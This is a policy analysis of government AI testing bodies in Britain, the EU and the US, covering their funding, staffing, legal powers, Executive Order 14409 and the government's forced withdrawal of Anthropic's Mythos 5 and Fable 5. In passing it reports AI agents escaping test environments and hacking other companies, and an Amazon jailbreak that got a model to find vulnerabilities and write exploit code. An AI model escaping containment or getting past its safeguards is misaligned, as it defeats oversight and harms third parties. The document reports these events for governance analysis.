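Still, UK AISI's stability depends on the goodwill of ministers, who have already changed the institute several times. In February 2025 the science secretary replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Rost counts two changes to the institute's mandate in its first 15 months and notes that bias and discrimination ended up outside its scope. Concentrating on security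 has probably helped the institute build depth in cyber and biological testing, but it can no longer help people worried about, for example, a model that discriminates in hiring.

In July 2026 Burnham's government dissolved the science ministry that had housed the institute and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute also has new leaders. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors, 14 months after the interim director was appointed.

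An earlier UK government promised to give the institute a basis in law, partly to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers sounded less keen by July 2025, when Clark (2025) was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark replied, in the written answer *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. For example, a medical regulator would oversee AI in medicine and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banking. This approach is sensible for many products, but it does little about a model that causes harm inside its developer's laboratory, or whose weights the developer has already published.

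Pressure for legal powers has since grown. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reported a call for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and step in when it identifies harm. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

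But such powers could damage the institute's working relationship with developers. Engineers may speak more freely to a research partner than to an inspector, and a company under a legal duty may hand over only what the law requires. The committee itself observes that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling models in Britain, but a company might then release its models there late or not at all. A modest first step would be to require the institute to tell Parliament whenever a developer refuses a request for access, which would place no burden on cooperative companies.

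### Independence and a channel to decision-makers

Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to go easy on it. UK AISI's published record is fairly reassuring. The institute published its unfavourable findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it has investigated the Mythos 5 incident publicly, although the incident embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic. But outsiders can judge only what the institute publishes, and they would probably never know if someone had softened a finding before publication.

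Money and careers also tie the British state to the companies. The new AI Biosecurity Lab that HM Treasury announced in October will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from UK AISI, but its researchers may find it awkward to criticise companies that supply so much of their resources. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Neither case involves a distorted test, but both show how easily a government can form close ties with the few companies it needs to examine.

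A testing body also needs someone in power to read its findings. UK AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the next day he read parts of their letter to MPs and published it. The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also said that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The directors called their conclusion "highly uncertain", and Burnham read those words out too, which is encouraging because politicians often leave out researchers' caveats.

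On the same day, the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute was not the only influence on Burnham, who said that his intervention also came out of conversations with AI companies and other leaders. But few technical agencies get a hearing so quickly. Personal links help. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September, Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

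The institute has been slower to respond to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a September letter that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date eventually proposed fell during a recess. The institute's closeness to the prime minister could also become a problem if its findings embarrassed the government.

### The EU AI Office: powers first, testers later

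The EU AI Office has the authority that UK AISI lacks. Its enforcement powers, in force since August 2026, cover every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the company is based. The office can first ask for documents. If these don't establish whether a company is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, one that could do serious harm across the EU), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the European Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, or it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

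Lawyers can do much of this work for the office until a company disputes a technical point. A developer might argue, for example, that a worrying test result came from bad elicitation or that a new safeguard has solved the problem. The office then needs people who can rerun the test. The think tank Pour Demain recommended a minimum of 160 people for 2030. That would give the EU a somewhat larger team than the 100 or more technical staff at UK AISI today, although a supervisor also needs lawyers and investigators.

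The first big test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, the EU has strong powers over models on the market but much weaker ones before release, when UK AISI does some of its most useful work.

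Rost's ratings, made before the new powers took effect, also suggest that the two systems have nearly opposite strengths. On whether anyone outside the companies has the authority to correct or halt an AI system, Rost rates the EU AI Act "adequate" and UK AISI "failing". On accountability, Rost rates the EU "strained" and UK AISI "adequate", partly because UK AISI publishes its evaluations. These are one analyst's judgements, and the EU ratings are only a rough guide to the AI Office because they cover the whole Act, including rules that national authorities enforce.

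### How other countries compare

Most governments have less testing capacity than Britain and less authority than the EU. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to 31 August 2026 to place each of 24 countries in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. Its writers were mostly from Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The top two tiers indicate "relatively stable arrangements".

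| Area | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Detecting and monitoring risks | about two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | more than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | nearly half |
| Red teaming, system evaluation and safety audits | fewer than 40% |
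| Sharing risk information across borders and joint exercises | fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | about a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | about one-fifth |

Countries seem to find it easier to write rules and standards than to test systems. According to the study, this is because safety research and red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its faults, depend more directly on expert teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. The 13 high-income countries are better prepared overall than the other 11, though income doesn't explain all the differences.

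The study has important limits. It relies on public information, which favours governments that publish strategies and may miss a skilled team inside an intelligence agency. Its grades reflect whether arrangements exist and look stable, not whether they would catch a dangerous model. Its contributors include people from AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. It covers only 24 countries, so "about one-fifth" means roughly five. The study warns readers not to treat it as a ranking or to draw conclusions about countries outside the sample.

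Governments that have AI safety institutes can still differ widely in their capacity to test models. Australia's new AI Safety Institute will have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies elsewhere, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. The responsible minister insists that it will have comparable features and can address the risks. That may be true for some tasks, but a small budget means fewer specialists and fewer attempts at each test.

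### What joint testing offers a state without a laboratory

A government with no laboratory can begin with shared tools. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running standardised tests, so even a small team elsewhere can use it on any model it can access. Open-weight models are a sensible place to start because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects their low cost and easy access to speed their adoption worldwide.

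A small state can contribute local knowledge. Its officials may know how people phrase dangerous requests in their own language, or how the country's hospitals and power companies use AI, and testers in London or Washington are unlikely to think of all this. In exchange, the officials get tested methods and can compare their results with those of more experienced teams.

Access to unreleased models is harder to share than expertise. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, but a developer that lets the institute examine a model has not promised access to anyone else. A partner government may therefore receive the institute's conclusions without the logs behind them. It would still need a few specialists of its own to ask how many attempts the testers made, what tools the model had and whether it cheated. Without those specialists, the government would mostly be depending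 on another state instead of a company.

Joint testing also depends on politics. Rost describes the international network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal after the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. That now looks somewhat too pessimistic, since UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But cooperation between two of the most experienced testers does little for a country with no testers of its own. Judging by the World Internet Conference's figures, many governments seem to attend international meetings without a stable way to exchange information about risks.

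### Hiring specialists into US federal service

The US government has trouble hiring people who understand the leading AI companies' models, and pay is the most obvious obstacle. Mahmood gives the 2025 salary limit for most federal employees as $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Bonuses don't close the gap. An agency can add 25 percent of salary, for a maximum of $244,000. With approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), it can add 50 percent, which would bring the total to $292,800, but a separate limit normally caps total pay at $250,600. OPM can exempt posts it considers critical, and Mahmood wants it to do so for some AI roles.

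Ordinary federal hiring is also slow, with rigid rules for ranking and interviewing candidates. OPM has let agencies skip many of these rules for technical AI jobs through 2028, and Mahmood considers attracting good candidates the harder problem. Security clearances add to the delay and normally require US citizenship, which excludes many researchers who came from abroad. A testing body can give unclassified work to people without clearances, but they can't help with the weapons questions, where a government's knowledge is most valuable.

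Conflicts of interest may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Employees of AI companies often hold shares in them, and federal ethics rules can require a new official to sell those shares. The rule is reasonable, since nobody should profit from the success of a model they test. In many agencies, an official could instead keep the shares and stay out of decisions about that company. That works badly in a testing office, because a handful of developers account for most of the work and a poor result for one company may raise the value of its rivals.

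Some experts join the government despite these obstacles. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Some specialists will accept far less money for work they consider important, but an agency that depends on such people may struggle to replace them when they leave.

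One existing remedy is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. It brings in groups of 1,000 fellows for technical jobs lasting one or two years, and it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Mahmood proposes that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries, or $50,000 each, which implies average pay of about $150,000. Many people therefore seem willing to consider government work at well below industry rates. However, few fellows are likely to be experts in testing frontier models, and those who learn on the job may leave just as they become useful.

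Mahmood also suggests a part-time reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. This could suit a department that needs help installing software, but it would be a poor fit for a testing body because a reservist from an AI company might end up evaluating their employer's model or a competitor's. Borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, which federal law already allows, would usually cause fewer conflicts of interest.

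The most promising proposal for testing is a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme, modelled on an existing Pentagon scheme. It would let the head of an agency hire up to 20 specialists outside the normal procedures and pay them above the usual range. CAISI has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so even a few of them would noticeably increase what it could test. These hires would probably still have to sell their shares, which could cost an early employee of a successful AI company far more than any government salary would make up.

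## The US testing centre and its powers since 2023

The United States began testing frontier models at about the same time as Britain. On 30 October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the order established the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Biden's administration placed it in NIST, which specialises in measurement and helps industry agree on standards but has almost no power to tell companies what to do.

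An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The institute continued without its founding order until June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

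The US centre dropped "Safety" from its name four months after its British counterpart did, and its mission changed in a similar direction. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards security, such as protection from cyberattacks. CAISI has so far kept testing models, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model and asked the public for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. Its name changed again after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

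### What five developers have agreed to

CAISI can examine unreleased American models because five developers let it. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Meta, another American developer of large models, was not one of the five.

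NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the agreements' terms. CAISI may evaluate a model before and after its release and do research with the developer. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can ask a model secret questions. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

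These terms give a testing body much of the access it needs, but they are voluntary. Transformer points out that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI. A developer can decline to hand over a model, or release it before the testers have finished.

The terms can also change with political priorities. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. The original agreements gave CAISI access to each company's major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

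By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements, a respectable pace for a small office. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, since an afternoon with a standard benchmark and several weeks of work by a dozen specialists would each count as one. It also doesn't show whether any developer delayed or changed a model as a result.

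CAISI has fewer powers than the US agency that tests cars. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the results, shares them with the public and sets national safety standards. CAISI also has some very good engineers, but it cannot set binding standards, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its own reports on models.

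### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, Transformer had put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost six times that.

The difference comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. CAISI has this in addition to the $10 million Congress provides.

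| | ABC News | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | $10 million | $10 million |
| One year's share of the loan | not counted | $5 million |
| Total for the year | $10 million | about $15 million |
| UK AISI's budget as a multiple | about 8 | almost 6 |
| British budget this implies | about $80 million | just under $90 million |

The last row shows that the two sources roughly agree about Britain. The larger American figure better reflects what CAISI can spend this year, and the smaller one what it can count on. A specialist thinking of leaving a secure job would probably care more about the smaller figure. Unless Congress provides more, CAISI will lose a third of its funding when the loan runs out, while Britain has promised its institute another £120 million.

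Ten million dollars would employ fewer than 20 software engineers for a year at the AI industry's median pay for the job, which is more than $500,000, and would leave nothing for computers, offices or other staff. CAISI's own salaries are much lower.

CAISI's staff numbers are less certain. Transformer reports only that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people, though the estimate depends on who counts as staff. ABC News reports that some CAISI staff have recently left, but doesn't say how many.

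Together the two ratios suggest that UK AISI has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee as CAISI. Funding per employee matters because good testing takes a lot of computing as well as skilled people. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors, and a tester who rents processors pays for every extra attempt. But UK AISI has priority access to public computing resources.

The Washington think tank IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would put it roughly level with Britain. Lawmakers have proposed amounts from $20 million to $100 million, according to Transformer. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, according to ABC News. Developers have a reason to want official testing, since it helps them win customers' trust.

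### Three directors since April

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but the White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's removal may also have put off other candidates. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them, and the removal suggested that someone could lose the job because of a past employer.

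The next director, Chris Fall, had a more conventional background in government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. He resigned in July after three months in the job. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November, ABC News reported that they still had not.

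The testing itself seems to have continued despite this. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 days after Fall resigned. Experienced evaluators can run a cyber range without a director's guidance, but they need a director to recruit colleagues, argue for funding, and bring inconvenient findings to a cabinet secretary. Raman has to do all this while also running the rest of NIST.

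In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce.

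ABC News described a looser arrangement in November, citing two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear whether the three officials have formally moved or who now has final authority over CAISI's work.

Critics fear that CAISI will lose its independence. An official who reports to the president's staff may soften a finding that embarrasses a favoured company, or the staff may do so afterwards. Others think CAISI will gain influence and perhaps money. This view has some merit, because independence inside Commerce had not given CAISI's findings much influence. Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the administration's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in mid-2026, although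 Commerce formally made that decision.

UK AISI has kept publishing unwelcome findings since Andy Burnham moved it into the prime minister's own department in July, so closeness to the head of government need not ruin a testing body. Anyone can compare what the institute publishes with what ministers say. CAISI's results, however, now stay mostly inside the government, its reporting line is informal, and it has no permanent director to object if someone rewrites a conclusion. The critics therefore have the stronger argument, although nobody has shown that the White House has altered a finding.

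### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies a new process for examining powerful models. A month earlier, according to Axios, the administration had been considering clearance of new models before release, a sharp change from its earlier preference for innovation without guardrails. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), is more modest. It covers only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and developers choose whether to participate.

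Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including, where appropriate, powerful AI models. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs.

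Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process that measures models' cyber abilities and sets the level at which a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define the term, so nobody without a clearance can check what the threshold is.

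The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as needed, others at the Pentagon. Because the NSA spies on foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, few organisations know more about real cyberattacks.

Here is how the process would go for a developer that has nearly finished a model with strong hacking skills:

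1. The developer asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA's director decides on the basis of the classified tests.
2. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against theft.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their systems.
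4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

Every step depends on the developer. The order gives the government no right to learn that an unreleased model exists and no power to delay a release if the tests go badly. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the administration used export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer may therefore find it unwise to refuse. It may also decide that showing the government less will reduce the risk of restrictions on its model.

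The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that granted two days would still comply. They also end when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public can use it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

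A month is enough for a decent first look at a model's hacking skills, since UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release. It is short for an experiment with human volunteers, or for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But the industry's objection to 90 days is still reasonable. If the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind, a three-month wait before each American release would use up much of the US lead in released models.

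The order does not mention CAISI. It gives Commerce a role in designing the process, through NIST's director, though BGR reports that even this was missing from the May draft. It does not require the NSA's director to consult Commerce about a particular model. Raman currently heads both NIST and CAISI, so CAISI has a say in the design, but only because its own leadership post is vacant.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. There are good reasons to keep the threshold secret, since publishing it would reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA and let developers tune their models to score just below it. But testers who elicit a model's abilities poorly will underestimate them,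 and that error is hard for anyone else to notice when the process is classified. The Federation also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Being chosen is valuable to a company because it can then use a powerful model before its competitors can.

The Congressional Research Service also identifies a few practical problems. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for its clearinghouse. The order leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will need and which organisations should do the technical work. If federal computers hold sensitive details about many frontier models, they also become a more attractive target for thieves.

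### The August tests and the Super Intelligence Force

The agencies' 60-day deadline fell on Saturday 1 August. The following Monday, a White House official announced that the administration had settled the details of the cyber tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days before the announcement, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during cyber tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

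The voluntary tests measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the previous week to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models.

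Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, since leaked questions are worthless. But the government could publish the basic rules, such as which companies take part, how long testers usually get and what happens after a bad result, without helping hackers. Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in this framework, but outsiders can't easily tell how large that role is.

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would check whether they keep to it. CAISI would be an obvious candidate to do this, but checking promises across a whole industry differs from testing a model, and its few dozen staff already have a full workload.

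Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the group, which reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

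The three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. Kupor's membership could help with testing indirectly, because his office can exempt specialist jobs from federal pay limits. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries will also serve. Press accounts of the membership do not mention Lutnick or anyone else from Commerce, the department that runs CAISI.

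Under its charter, the group is to plan for AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when companies come to steer the officials who are supposed to oversee them, and a presidential task force that takes it seriously could do some good. But Clayton has already rejected a coordinated slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive had proposed to allow more time to evaluate new models. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

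Clayton will first produce a report on the technology's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. It will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. Recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better with their existing powers, so new legal authority doesn't seem to be under consideration. The White House has separately asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on risks. Either group could use CAISI's evaluations, which may be the government's best evidence about unreleased models.

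### What the country has and what it lacks

The United States is well placed by most measures of expertise. CAISI's technical staff have a strong reputation, and few other governments have agreements with so many leading developers. US national-security agencies also understand some threats better than any AI company does. CAISI draws on their knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, which tests AI for national-security risks. The taskforce's founding members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

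This cooperation partly makes up for CAISI's small size. A nuclear weapons specialist at the Energy Department can help judge a model's answers without transferring to the Commerce Department. Three days after signing the June order, Trump instructed several national-security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced models, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

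Dividing the work has a cost, though. At least seven bodies now have a part in it:

| Body | Its part |
|---|---|
| CAISI | manages the agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations |
| NSA | decides which models are covered, on the basis of classified cyber tests |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks |
| CISA | helps design the cyber tests and defends civilian networks |
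| Treasury | leads the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| White House science and cyber offices | were to supervise three senior CAISI officials under the October plan |
| Super Intelligence Force | coordinates policy and is preparing a report on risks |

No one on this list is clearly responsible for forming a single overall judgement about a model. If CAISI found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the June order would not apply, because it covers only cyber abilities. CAISI could tell the developer and its contacts in other agencies. After that, the response would depend on who in the White House took an interest. IFP recommends that the White House specify each agency's responsibilities, which would cost very little.

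The shortage of money is the most pressing weakness, since it limits the tests CAISI can run this month. A permanent director would also make an immediate difference, and the administration could appoint one without Congress. The lack of a legal right to examine models matters less for now because the developers are cooperating, but it would matter a great deal if one of them stopped. CAISI could then test that company's next model only after its release, through the public interface and with the safeguards switched on.

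## What happens when a government cannot judge a model for itself

The case for giving governments technical capacity rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Governments will have to make consequential decisions about frontier models.
2. To decide well, they need evidence from people who have no stake in the outcome.
3. A government without technical capacity can't obtain that evidence.
4. It will therefore allow some models it should stop, stop some it should allow, or side with whoever has the most influence.

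*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argues that Washington can't reliably measure the risks of frontier models, hasn't settled how to respond to them, and lacks an institution designed for either job. Events in the summer of 2026 support much of this argument. The US government forced one company's best models off the market and asked another company to delay a launch, and no government test prevented AI agents from breaking into a third company. But these events also suggest that the government had more expertise than it used.

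### Whether a government has to decide at all

A government could try to avoid making bad decisions about AI models by not making any. Developers know their own models best, and they have commercial reasons to be careful, since a bank won't keep paying for software that exposes its accounts. Other companies also monitor them. For example, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within two days of its launch.

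Companies and their customers are less reliable judges of a product when the harm falls on somebody else, though they probably judge better than the government whether it is worth buying. A hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model may never have been a customer of the model's developer, so it cannot put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription. Leaving everything to the market could eventually hurt the industry too. CNAS warns that an AI catastrophe could provoke a public backlash, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades.

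The Trump administration tried to stay out of release decisions. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of them. When Amazon reported its discovery to the government, officials still had to work out how serious it was.

### How Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the planned release several times and officials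 had not objected.

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy mentioned a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards, and that the officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

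On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's side says that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after realising that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

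The two sides still disagree about how Anthropic behaved that day. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported an allegation by Trump's adviser David Sacks that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives had been in touch within 15 minutes. The senior official gave Anthropic's reaction as the reason for the export controls, although that reaction does not affect how dangerous the models were.

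### What the Amazon report proved

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. An obvious next step was to try the same tasks on weaker models already on the market. If those models did just as well, the jailbreak added little risk.

Anthropic ran this comparison and reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the demonstration attack, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could check it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask.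 Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

The government had a better argument than this suggests. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national-security threats because none had surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. On this view, the flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than how quickly outsiders had got past the safeguards, because the next jailbreak might expose far more.

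Anthropic was therefore arguing about what one jailbreak had released, and the government about what might happen if the safeguards failed completely. To settle the matter, officials needed to know how likely a complete failure was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This is reassuring evidence, but it doesn't prove that no such jailbreak exists.

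Officials may also have worried about foreign access to the models. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain them, according to Freifeld, who reported on a copy for Reuters. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. News accounts suggested the company was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

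If foreign access was the real concern, Amazon's report may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not have addressed that concern. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because according to Bailey there was still no official notice in mid-July of what had triggered the order or why it had ended.

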